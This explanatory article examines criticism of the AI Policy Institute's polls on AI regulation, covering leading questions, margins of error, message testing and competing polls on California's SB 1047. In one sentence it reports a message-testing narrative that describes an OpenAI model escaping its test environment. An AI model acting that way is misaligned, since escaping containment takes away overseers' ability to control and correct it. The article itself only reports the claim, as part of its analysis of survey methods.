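# The dispute over the AI Policy Institute's polls on AI regulation

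## What is the AI Policy Institute, and what did its polls find?

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) is a US research and advocacy group that Daniel Colson founded in 2023. In 2023 and 2024 it published a series of polls in which large majorities of American voters said they wanted AI development to be slower and more closely regulated. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argued that surveys and message tests by groups worried about AI risk were tools of persuasion, and people who wanted AI built faster said AIPI's questions were leading. The dispute mattered because much AI law was still unwritten, and polls were one way to show legislators what voters wanted. In 2024 TIME called federal legislation unlikely before that year's election, while California was debating SB 1047, a bill on safety duties and liability for developers of the largest AI models.

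### The institute and its critics

Colson came to AI policy from start-ups. He had co-founded Reserve, which offers financial services in countries with high inflation, and a personal assistant company called CampusPA. He had also researched military theory and catastrophic risk. AIPI stated its purpose openly in its August 2023 launch release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. It wrote that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it would fill that role. It planned to establish itself with lawmakers as an expert on AI safety through polling, and to "pressure lawmakers to take action". Its core mission was to demonstrate that the public has valid concerns about AI and is looking for regulation. It committed to this mission before conducting most of its surveys, which is odd for a pollster.

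AIPI repeated this statement of purpose under its releases for at least a year. The statement still appeared, with small changes, below AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* in September 2024. It also conceded that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics", meaning that AI mattered less to voters than other issues did, whichever side they took on it.

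By 2026 AIPI had changed how it presents itself. On its website it now calls itself an independent research organisation that works to advance public understanding of powerful AI systems, and in June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) described the institute's work as "independent research and polling". Neither description includes the phrase about shaping opinion. Colson is still executive director. He also founded and runs the AI Policy Network, a separate non-profit that does advocacy and lobbying, so some of the work of pressing lawmakers now happens outside AIPI. The two organisations are still closely connected, though. Mark Beall is AIPI's president, and when the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reported a poll of battleground districts early that year, it quoted him, speaking for the AI Policy Network, on the need for "AI legislation now".

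AIPI is also blunter with donors than on its website. Its 2026 fundraising page on Manifund, a site where charitable projects seek funding, says its mission is to channel public concern into effective governance, and lists polling among the ways it helps to align politicians' incentives. The page is also the best public record of AIPI's finances. AIPI put its 2026 budget at $3.87 million, about a quarter of it for polling, research and events, and said it had received roughly $2.3 million in the previous twelve months. Two grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund concerned with humanity's long-term survival, made up $1.635 million of the money it itemised, and individual donors also gave. These figures are too recent to show who paid for the 2023 and 2024 polls.

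The best-known critic, Weiss-Blatt, is a media researcher with a doctorate in communication. She wrote a book on the press backlash against technology companies and has published *AI Panic* since September 2023. In her year-end article for Techdirt, *2023*, she argued that fear of human extinction from AI, backed by money from the effective altruism movement, had taken over AI regulation and media coverage that year. According to Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, her two-part "AI Panic Campaign" accused AI safety groups of testing narratives to manipulate public opinion.

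The accelerationists are a looser group of investors, founders and online commentators who want AI developed faster and oppose most rules that would slow it. AIPI polled on their views directly. In July 2024 it asked nearly 1,000 people to rate positions that Donald Trump and his allies had taken on AI. Digital Future Daily, the newsletter that got the results first, suggested in *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024) that they might give "out-there accelerationists" pause. In a later release, AIPI compared Elon Musk's position with the "hands-off approach" of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and reported that voters preferred Musk's by 62% to 11%.

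### Four national polls

| Fieldwork | Polling firm | Voters or respondents | Stated margin of error | Margin for a simple random sample of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–21 July 2023 | YouGov | 1,001 | ±3.3 | ±3.1 |
| 2–6 September 2023 | YouGov | 1,118 | ±3.2 | ±2.9 |
| 15 January 2024 | not named | 1,021 | ±5.1 | ±3.1 |
| 3 May 2024 | not named | 1,053 | ±4.9 | ±3.0 |

AIPI launched in August 2023 with the July survey, which it gave first to Axios for an *Exclusive poll*. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* reported that 62% of voters were concerned about AI, 21% were excited and 16% were neutral. The survey also found that 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, while 13% did. A smaller majority supported a federal agency to regulate AI. AIPI accurately described the margin as more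 than three to one, but The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* gave the full split as 56% for, 14% against and 30% unsure.

AIPI was careless with some of the launch numbers. Its release gave the share who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% at the top and 86% further down. AIPI also reported that 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. But the survey catalogue in AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) lists 72% to 12% on one AIPI question and 82% to 8% on another, which people answered after reading brief arguments. AIPI seems to have taken one number from each. More people wanted to slow development than speed it up on both questions, but the inconsistencies make the coverage hard to follow because reporters went on to quote different figures from these pairs.

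In its September survey, AIPI moved from general worry to specific policies. The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reported that 73% would hold AI companies liable for harms from their technology and 11% would not. It also found that 77% supported a law requiring political advertisers to disclose their use of AI, while 10% opposed it, and that 64% supported a government body to audit AI, while 14% opposed it. Voters agreed less on whether policy should address powerful unknown threats or weaker known ones, with 46% choosing the unknown threats and 22% the known. AIPI's 13 September release, *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, added that 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful models (letting anyone download and alter them) and 23% supported it.

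In January 2024, ten months before the presidential election, AIPI asked voters about candidates. The main finding of the AI Policy Institute's *New Poll* was that 76% of voters, including 71% of Republicans, preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI to one who favours a hands-off policy. AIPI included a reason in each option: the first candidate wants regulation because the risks are so large, and the second wants none because the economic benefits could be so significant. The shares for the two candidates add up to exactly 100%, as do the shares who said government should do more (77%) or less (23%) to regulate AI. The communications firm Seven Letter (2024) reproduced the question about government in a slide deck with only those two answers, so someone who thought the present level of regulation was about right would have had no answer to choose. The consumer group Public Citizen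 still cited the January figures, along with those from the launch, in a 2026 memo, *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*.

The May survey is the easiest to examine closely because its toplines (the questions with the overall percentage for each answer) include the complete wording. The sheet, the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, doesn't give a year, but it must be from 2024, because AIPI commissioned its first poll in July 2023 and matched the May sample to the 2020 election result, which would have been out of date by May 2025.

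AIPI asked these 1,053 people about the speed of AI progress in two ways. When it asked whether progress should be going faster or slower, with no option in between, 83% chose slower and 17% faster. When it asked whether they agreed that it would be a good thing if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", and let them answer "not sure", 50% agreed, 33% disagreed and 17% were not sure. A headline could accurately have reported either 83% or 50%. Part of the gap between those two figures reflects a difference in meaning, since a person can want AI to go a bit slower without wanting it stopped. The rest presumably comes from people with weak views or none, who had to pick a side on the first question but could answer "not sure" to the second.

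The parties also divided differently on the two versions of the question. When asked to choose between faster and slower, 82% of Democrats and 90% of Republicans chose slower, the bipartisan agreement that Colson liked to stress. When asked about stopping or significantly slowing AI, 76% of Republicans agreed, compared with 43% of Democrats and 35% of independents.

For most of its policy questions in May, AIPI named a proposal, summarised what supporters and opponents said, and then asked respondents for their view, with "don't know" as an option. After one such summary, 56% opposed open-sourcing powerful models, 15% supported it and 29% did not know. On exports, 64% favoured a ban on sending powerful models to potential adversaries, 13% opposed it and 23% were undecided.

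Some of the numbers were lower than in 2023. According to AI Impacts, 62% of respondents in AIPI's 2023 polling agreed with the statement about stopping or significantly slowing AI, 12 points more than in May. Distrust of executives fell from 82% to 73%, on similar wording. Opinion may have shifted, or the people polled in May may have differed from those on YouGov's panel, and two polls are not enough to tell which.

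### Weights and margins

All four polls used online panels of a kind made up largely of volunteers who take surveys for small rewards. The respondents never match the electorate exactly, so the pollster weights their answers. If 40% of voters have a degree but only 30% of the sample does, each graduate's answer counts for 40/30, or about 1.33 answers, and everyone else's for 60/70, or about 0.86. Pollsters weight by several characteristics at once. AP-NORC (2026), for instance, adjusts for age, gender, region, race, education and presidential vote. For the May poll, AIPI used education, gender, race, 2020 vote and "survey engagement".

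The margin of error is the range of chance error that comes from interviewing a sample instead of everybody. For a simple random sample of *n* people it is, at the usual 95% level,

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the share giving an answer. The formula gives its largest value at *p* = 0.5, and that is the figure pollsters normally quote. The last column of the table above comes from it. AIPI's stated margins for January and May 2024 are much wider, about what one would get from random samples of 370 and 400 people. Heavy weighting is the likely cause, because when some answers count for far more than others the sample behaves like a smaller one. Results for one party are shakier again. If Republicans were about a third of the May sample, their 76% has a margin of about seven points.

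A more basic problem is that the formula assumes random selection, whereas people on a volunteer panel chose to join. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US pollsters, has called a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample misleading. The pollster Gary Langer (2026) reminded AAPOR's annual conference of this in *Opt-in Online Research*. Most commercial online polls have the same weakness, so it is not a particular fault of AIPI's. A lead of 76% to 24% would also remain if the margin were twice as wide.

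The margin of sampling error doesn't account for the effects of question wording. AAPOR (2023) notes that no poll has a measurable overall margin of error, because sampling is only one source of error, and Fox News warns beneath its own polls that question wording and order can influence results. A pollster who interviewed every voter in the country would have no sampling error but could still get 83% from one question and 50% from the other.

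### Leading questions, push polls and message tests

A leading question makes one answer more likely than a neutral wording would, whether or not the pollster intends it. *Accidentally Leading Respondents*, by a pollster who writes as cauldronllc, describes a survey that asked former Biden voters which issue had mattered most to them. The choices included "the economy", "healthcare" and "ending Israel's violence in Gaza". The Gaza option came first with 29%, but it was also the only one in charged language, which told respondents what the sponsor cared about. The pollster argues that advocacy groups easily make this mistake because they put the phrases they use every day into the questionnaire, and suggests reading each question as a respondent would to see whether one can guess its author's views.

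"Push poll" is a much more serious charge, at least in the strict sense. AAPOR (2022) says that push polls "are not surveys at all". They are campaign calls disguised as polls, made to sway large numbers of voters rather than to collect their answers. Typical signs are a handful of uniformly negative questions, a sponsor that gives a false name or none, and many thousands of calls. AIPI's national polls do not fit this description. AIPI put its name to the results, published the toplines, and interviewed about a thousand people at a time, too few to sway an electorate. If these polls persuaded anyone, it was the legislators and journalists who read the results. However, some people use "push poll" more loosely to mean any poll with strongly leading questions, and that charge can only be checked by examining the wording of each question.

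Message testing uses a survey to measure which arguments or phrases move respondents most. AAPOR considers it legitimate even when the messages are as harsh as a campaign advertisement, provided they are not false or misleading and respondents are treated fairly. AIPI tested messages in January 2024 by showing voters unattributed quotations from politicians about AI and asking whether each made them more or less likely to support the candidate. Calls for responsible regulation did best, and remarks by Senator Ted Cruz that made light of worries about AI did worst. Such results can help a candidate choose what to say, but they are poor evidence of how many people already hold a view. *Accidentally Leading Respondents* advises advocacy groups that test their own language to treat the number they get as an upper limit on support.

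## What did the critics object to, and how did AIPI answer?

Weiss-Blatt's main criticism is also of message testing. In "The AI Panic Campaign", a two-part article finished in October 2023, she argued that AI-risk groups use surveys to find the messages that best convince people AI will cause human extinction, then use those messages to build support for restrictions. According to Ben's Bites, she named the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory. These groups broke their results down by age, gender and politics, and found, for example, that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. They then sent governments proposals such as a ban on training AI systems with more than a certain amount of computing power.

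She repeated the argument six months later in a Techdirt article, *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* (2024). AI safety organisations, she wrote, "constantly examine" how to target messages about extinction and a moratorium at people of different parties, ages, education levels and occupations. She thought the extreme framing was meant "to motivate policymakers to adopt stringent rules". Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, added that such rules could stop useful innovation. They also granted that AI can do real harm and that many of its critics make level-headed arguments.

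Weiss-Blatt is right that this testing goes on. A recent example is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a message. Engagious tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in separate groups, and concluded that one "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails" worked with all four. The narrative starts with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describes an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and ends with future catastrophes.

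It is harder to say whether this is manipulation. A group that sincerely expects a disaster and looks for the clearest way to say so is doing what most political campaigns do. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng (2026), the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote that he respects people who honestly fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that look for "whatever messages will turn people against AI". His example was a large study by a British group, which he learned about from Weiss-Blatt's newsletter. The study found that the extinction message had largely failed, while messages about AI-enabled warfare and environmental damage worked better.

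That result also shows a limit to message testing, because campaigners had pushed the extinction message for years and the public had not taken it up. Weiss-Blatt herself wrote, in the summary of a 2026 issue of *AI PANIC* listed on Reletter, that "human extinction" narratives had "failed to resonate with the public".

### The survey of AI researchers

In April 2023, months before AIPI launched, Weiss-Blatt attacked another survey, in which AI Impacts had asked machine-learning researchers how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, cited the survey in a talk called *The AI Dilemma*, where audiences heard that half of more than 700 researchers put the chance at 10% or higher.

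Weiss-Blatt examined the anonymised data in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. Of the 738 respondents, 149 answered the general extinction question and 162 answered a version about humans failing to control AI. Only 81 people gave a probability of 10% or more, a count she took from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Since 81 is half of 162, the talk was right about the share but badly wrong about the number of people.

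The small counts are a weaker objection to the survey itself. AI Impacts put these questions to only some of its respondents, which is a common way to shorten a long questionnaire. A random sample of 162 would have a margin of error of about eight points, which is wide but usable. The response rate is a bigger problem, because only 17% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply than people who don't. Weiss-Blatt was also right to complain that the question gave no time period, so one researcher could have had the next 20 years in mind and another the next 500.

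Weiss-Blatt's documented criticism of surveys concerns these other groups, not AIPI, and there is no good reason to think she called AIPI's work "push polls". In Techdirt's *2024* she criticised the Center for AI Policy, a separate organisation that is easily confused with AIPI because their names are similar.

The accelerationist and industry side complained that AIPI asked leading questions, but the named critics who spelled out such objections were mostly talking about other surveys or about AI-safety advocates in general. Their arguments still apply wherever AIPI's wording has the same faults. AIPI's defence lies mainly in how it wrote and published its polls, because Colson's statements in the releases are about what the results should mean for policy.

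### The December 2023 poll

In its poll of 13 December 2023, AIPI asked 1,222 American adults about the EU's AI Act, a broad law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. European negotiators had just agreed on the act. AIPI reported that 48% wanted the EU to pass it and 13% did not, and that 64% wanted similar rules in the United States, with testing requirements for powerful "foundational" models. These are large general-purpose systems that companies build other products on.

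Few Americans were likely to know much about a European deal that was days old, so AIPI described it to respondents before asking their opinion. That was reasonable, but it means the results depend partly on the description. In its release, AIPI says it told respondents about the act's tiers and testing requirements, and it mentions no opposing argument. A neutral description would have included one, and a sentence about the cost to young European companies would have been enough. Opponents had grounds for objecting, since Weiss-Blatt later quoted Gabriele Mazzini, the act's lead author, as saying that "the regulatory bar maybe has been set too high".

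Several of the other questions lean towards caution too, at least as AIPI summarised them. The questionnaire itself may have had more balanced text around these phrases.

| Proposal, with AIPI's phrase | Result | What a neutral version would change |
|---|---|---|
| US testing rules, "prioritizing safety over speed" | 64% in favour | Drop the slogan, and say what testing might prevent and what it might cost |
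| The US leads in technology, and "that's why it should be a leader in setting the rules for AI" | 73% agree | Ask only whether the US should lead on rules |
| Power to shut down the riskiest AI research "if it is deemed necessary" | 64% for, 16% against | Say who would decide, and on what evidence |
| Tests to ensure that AI models "can not be used to create biological weapons" | 67% in favour | Ask about testing before release, without the weapons |
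| Oversight so that experiments with dangerous viruses "are conducted safely" | 83% agree | Describe the oversight and its cost to research |

The 73% is the least useful number in the table. Respondents had to give a single answer covering a fact about American technology, a claim about who should write the rules, and the "that's why" connecting them. Someone who thinks the United States leads in technology and should not regulate AI could easily have said yes because they agreed with the first part. The 83% has a different fault, since almost nobody favours unsafe experiments with dangerous viruses.

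The bioweapons question illustrates the objection to putting a hypothetical harm before the policy. AIPI also asked whether people were worried that bad actors could use AI to make bioweapons, and 68% were. In its release, AIPI described this as the result "when prompted". If the question about worry came first in the questionnaire, as it does in the release, many people would have been thinking about a biological attack when they answered the testing question. AIPI could have measured the effect by giving half the sample the questions in the opposite order.

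A sympathetic commenter, writing in a forum discussion among people mostly worried about AI, noticed the same tendency in one AIPI poll. The commenter wrote that many of the long, multi-paragraph questions somewhat favoured the cautious side, which biased the answers, but that plenty of the short ones did not have this problem. The commenter also thought the results were too consistent for any rewording to reverse them.

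AIPI's short questions mostly support this. In its May 2024 survey, AIPI asked how important AI regulation was in public policy. "Extremely important" and "somewhat important" each got 37%, "not very important" got 10% and "not at all important" got 4%. The question doesn't mention terrorists, viruses or technology companies, and respondents could answer "don't know". But the answers don't show what kind of regulation respondents had in mind, and an opponent of strict rules could also call the subject important.

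AIPI's best defence against the charge of leading questions is that different wordings produced similar results. YouGov's split-sample test of a proposed pause in AI development also found that background arguments made little difference. This evidence supports the direction of AIPI's results, but not their size. In the December poll, 48% supported the European law and 64% supported similar American rules. People may care more about American rules, or the phrase "safety over speed" may have raised support.

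Wording effects can be large on other subjects. In *How you word a poll question can have a large impact*, the pollster G. Elliott Morris (2026) reported that 76% of Americans supported a "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants, but only 45% supported "amnesty" for essentially the same people. He called this a problem for people who use polls "to tell politicians what voters want", which fairly describes AIPI's work. The effect could well be smaller on AI questions, because the parties have spent decades attaching feelings to particular words about immigration.

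### Forced choices and missing costs

In a forced-choice question, respondents must pick one of two packages. TIME quoted an example from a poll AIPI ran in late June 2024. One option was "taking a careful controlled approach", which meant blocking the release of any tool that could help terrorists or hostile countries attack the United States. The other was "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of Democrats and three-quarters of Republicans preferred the careful approach.

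AIPI did give a reason for the fast option, beating other countries, and many accelerationists would choose the same one. But the two packages differ in several ways at once. A voter who wants quick progress and also wants to keep dangerous tools from terrorists has to give up one of them, and most people will keep the protection from terrorists. It would be better to ask whether progress should be faster, slower or about the same speed as now, and to ask about dangerous tools separately. AIPI has kept some of this style. In June 2026 it reported that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to "a deregulatory approach", and that 86% wanted "a guaranteed off switch" for the most powerful systems, which hardly anyone would reject if it had no drawbacks.

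The technology policy analyst Adam Thierer had made the general complaint about costs in 2023. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, another article by Weiss-Blatt, quotes him as saying that doomers "tend to live in a tradeoff-free fantasy land". He meant that they rarely explain how their proposals would work or what society would give up. He was talking about policy proposals, but a poll question can leave out the same things. The phrase "safety over speed" in the December poll does indicate that testing would slow companies down, but it doesn't mention higher prices or small firms that could not afford the tests.

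In later polls, AIPI often included the other side's case, which is its most direct answer to the criticisms that its questions left out costs and gave one-sided background. The toplines from the AI Policy Institute (2025) include a typical example about cyber security requirements for AI. Respondents read that supporters say the requirements would protect vital systems from "foreign adversaries like China", while opponents say they are "burdensome regulation" that would deter innovation and make AI harder for everyone to access. Asked whom they agreed with more, 64% sided with the supporters and 15% with the opponents, while 21% were not sure. The share siding with supporters was 64% among both Democrats and Republicans.

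That question is much fairer than most in the December release. It is still a little uneven, because the argument for the rules names a foreign enemy while the argument against them is abstract. A stronger opposing argument might be that the rules would help the biggest companies keep out competitors. AIPI went furthest toward balanced wording when it wrote a poll on SB 1047 with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill.

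AIPI had more trouble being fair to accelerationists themselves. In late November 2023, it reported that voters "take a dim view" of effective accelerationism, a movement in favour of developing AI as fast as possible, "when informed about" its principles. Quoting a movement's supporters is a better way to find out what people think of it than using an opponent's summary. The Institute for Family Studies did roughly that in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showing voters unattributed quotations from five prominent people, including Sam Altman, Pope Leo XIV and Marc Andreessen. Voters agreed most with the pope and least with Andreessen. This test was imperfect too, because the institute chose the quotations, but it suggests that AIPI's summary was not the only reason effective accelerationism polled badly.

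### Opinions formed on the spot

Many people will answer a question about something they have never considered. Pollsters call these answers non-attitudes, and a description placed just before the question strongly influences them. This is a serious worry about any poll on a foreign law or a new kind of AI model.

The December results are partly reassuring, because 39% took neither side even after reading AIPI's description of the EU act. Respondents evidently did not feel obliged to give an opinion. AIPI then made poor use of this by leading its release with support "by nearly a 4:1 margin", which is correct for 48% against 13% but hides that fewer than half of respondents were in favour.

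Shallow agreement is harder to detect. At its launch, the AI Policy Institute reported that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, with almost no difference between the parties. Yet the study that Ng and Weiss-Blatt discussed found that warnings of extinction had little effect on people. Both findings can be true, because it is easy to agree that something "could eventually" happen, whereas a campaign needs people who will do something about it. A politician would be wrong to read the 76% as the share of voters who were alarmed.

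### The sponsor and the charge of push polling

Weiss-Blatt objected to AI Impacts partly because of who funded and ran it. Its fiscal sponsor was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AI to kill everyone, and it also received money from funders such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. She compared its researchers to an anti-vaccine activist studying vaccine safety. The same argument would apply to AIPI, which now gets much of its money from that fund and set out to shape opinion as well as measure it.

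A sponsor's views are a good reason to read the questions closely, but they don't show that any particular question is unfair. The influence of AIPI's views is easiest to see in what it chose to emphasise. Colson said of the December poll that Americans wanted policymakers to put up "yield and stop signs", a confident summary given that 48% supported the law in the main question about real legislation.

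AIPI responds by being open about its polls. It put its name on the December poll and linked to the full toplines and to the crosstabs, which give the results for each group of voters. It did the same in February 2026, and also explained that it weighted respondents by whether they had passed attention checks, questions designed to catch people who click without reading. Publishing a leading question lets critics quote the wording and run their own version, but it doesn't make the question less leading.

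The December poll, like AIPI's other national polls, was not a push poll in the strict sense. In the loose sense, the label fits some of its questions, such as the one containing "that's why", but not others. For example, AIPI asked who should be liable after people used Stability AI's image model to make fake pornography of real people. Respondents could blame the company or only the individuals, and 53% chose the company while 26% chose only the individuals.

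Other pollsters have since faced the same kind of criticism. In March 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, attacked an AI survey by Blue Rose Research. According to ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda*, the survey made people choose between help for American workers and incentives for technology companies, and presented as fact that the economy was "already rigged for the elite". Because the last slide was about which rhetoric "increases support for Democrats", ITIF considered the survey message testing presented as a poll. Its most serious charge was that Blue Rose had tested an advertisement claiming AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure ITIF said had no credible basis. If ITIF is right, that test would break AAPOR's rule against false or misleading messages, a worse fault than the slanted phrases in AIPI's December release.

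## What did the rival polls on California's SB 1047 show?

SB 1047 would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it would have let California's attorney general sue them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models and did not account for whether they were used in high-risk settings, but he did not mention public opinion.

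Both supporters and opponents of the bill commissioned polls, and the supporters polled first. In May, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group that co-sponsored the bill, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) was the first of three polls that the institute ran alone that summer. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, hired Bold Decision, where partner Adam Rosenblatt (2024) reported in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* that more voters opposed the bill than supported it. In September, YouGov ran a national survey for another co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, which was published as *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). AIPI also wrote a poll that month with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill.

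| Sponsor | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Gist of the wording | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | An unnamed proposal for safety tests and safeguards; no opposing argument | 77% | — | — |
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Safety tests and liability; arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% | 75% |
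| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | Safety tests and liability, in the bill as it then stood | 65% | 25% | 72% |
| California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | A new agency, fines for small start-ups, jobs leaving the state; no supporting argument | 28% | 46% (26% neutral) | 38% |
| AIPI | Late August | Californians | Safety tests and liability; arguments from both sides | 70% | — | — |
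| Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Nearly the same as in May | 78% | 12% | 87% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | Safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits; arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% | 71% |

Neither Binder's summary nor the American Prospect article reporting AIPI's late-August result includes a figure for opposition. The last column excludes people who were neutral or unsure, which makes the polls easier to compare.

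In the AI Policy Institute's own polls, the share of respondents who supported SB 1047 rose over the summer, from 59% in July to 65% in early August and later to 70%. Between July and early August, opposition also rose, and the share with no view fell from 22% to about 10%. Among people who took a side, support went from 75% to 72%, which is no real change.

AIPI used its early August poll to argue against amendments that the AI company Anthropic wanted. It reported that 69% wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17% preferred Anthropic's plan to hold companies liable only afterwards. Legislators still changed the bill substantially in the direction Anthropic wanted. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the final version let the attorney general sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. AIPI's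 July and September respondents were therefore judging somewhat different bills.

### The Chamber's question and AIPI's

| | Chamber of Commerce, August | AIPI, July |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the question | A question about AI bringing investment and jobs to California | Nothing; this was the first question |
| What the bill does | Creates an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", and fines "small startup companies" that don't implement "orders from state bureaucrats" | Requires safety tests, and makes developers liable if their models cause catastrophic harm and they did not take precautions |
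| Supporters' case | None | Future models could help with cyber attacks and biological weapons, so California must make sure developers are careful |
| Opponents' case | "Burdensome regulations" could drive companies, investment and jobs away | The bill would harm innovation, create red tape, push companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest; its supporters are fear mongering |
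| Possible answers | Support, oppose or neutral | Support, oppose or not sure |

AIPI and the Chamber both told respondents that the bill might drive companies out of California. AIPI's respondents also read several other objections, and 59% still supported the bill. The Chamber's respondents read no argument for the bill, and the question didn't mention safety.

The Chamber also described the bill inaccurately. As Brookings explains, small start-ups were exempt, because the duties fell only on developers who spent more than $100 million training a model or more than $10 million modifying one. These developers would have designed the details of their own safety plans. The Chamber described the agency more accurately. When it ran its poll, the bill still included a new Frontier Model Division to oversee developers, which AIPI had left out of its main July question. AIPI asked about the division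 separately, and 53% supported it, the lowest share for any of the eight parts of the bill that AIPI tested.

The order of the questions also helped the Chamber. Bold Decision first told people that experts estimated AI could bring California, a state of 39 million people, $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs in five years. It then asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 80% said very or somewhat important. Immediately afterward, respondents read that SB 1047 could take investment and jobs away.

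In his summary, Rosenblatt wrote that voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 would hurt innovation and jobs. None of the five questions he published asked voters whether they had that concern. It came from the wording of a question, but he reported it as if respondents had raised it.

The Chamber got its result into a Politico newsletter before it published the wording of its questions. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, obtained the questions and printed the main one in The American Prospect. Wiener told him it was "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and said it described "a made-up bill". Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that the language came directly from the bill and highlighted the financial penalties that developers could face. Her reply is a reasonable defence of mentioning fines, but not of mentioning "small startup companies",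 which the bill exempted, or of warning that companies would leave, which was a prediction by the bill's opponents. A survey of 1,005 people is not a push poll in the strict sense, but Wiener was right in the loose sense that the question was leading.

Lovely also quoted an anonymous Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill, who called the Chamber's question "really badly biased" and was surprised that it had produced only 46% opposition. The strategist thought AIPI's late-August question was "much fairer" because it at least tried to balance the arguments, though people could dispute its choice of arguments. The strategist belongs to Wiener's party, but the wording of the two questions supports this opinion.

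The bill's sponsors were one-sided in their own polls. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California, a co-sponsor, called the Chamber's poll "questionable at best and devious at worst". Two weeks later Economic Security Project Action, which also called itself a co-sponsor, polled voters without giving them any arguments against the bill. The poll's wording closely followed the text David Binder Research had used in May. Respondents read that companies would have to test their most powerful systems, and add "reasonable safeguards" if a system could be used, for example, to shut down the power grid or create biological weapons.

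The sponsors then claimed more than these numbers supported. Binder had asked about "the proposal" without naming SB 1047, months before the final amendments. The forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* quotes the sponsors' press release after the veto, which still listed "77% of California voters" in the coalition behind the bill. The 80% in the headline of Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) came from a second question, which asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill and gave no option for the unsure. Support was only two points higher than on the first question, while opposition rose from 12% to 20%. Most of the people who had been unsure seem to have chosen rejection when they had to pick.

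### Three answers from the same Californians

Support for the bill varied between questions in AIPI's July poll. In the first question, 59% of respondents supported the bill after reading both sides' arguments, 20% opposed it and 22% were not sure. The tenth question repeated the arguments and asked which side people agreed with more, and 57% chose the supporters and 16% the opponents. In the eleventh, 47% said their representatives in the state legislature should vote for the bill, 15% said they should not and 38% were not sure.

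AIPI did not ask Californians whether they would vote for SB 1047 themselves, so the 47% doesn't measure that. The drop of 12 points from the first question is large, and a different sample can't explain it, because the same people answered both. Nearly all the lost support went to "not sure", and opposition did not rise. Perhaps people who liked the sound of a policy were less willing to tell a legislator how to vote on it. The eleventh question also didn't describe the bill, and some people may have been getting tired.

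The questions in between make the drop more surprising. AIPI had asked about eight parts of the bill, one at a time and without mentioning any costs, and majorities supported all of them. One would expect that to raise support for the whole. (AIPI also muddled two of these results. In its July release, the AI Policy Institute gave support for safety testing as 73%, but in the toplines 73% is the figure for an emergency shutdown, and testing got 67%.)

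Three questions after the one that produced the 47% figure, AIPI asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough. This time respondents had no "not sure" option, and 60% chose "just right". Many of them must have said earlier that they didn't know whether the bill should pass.

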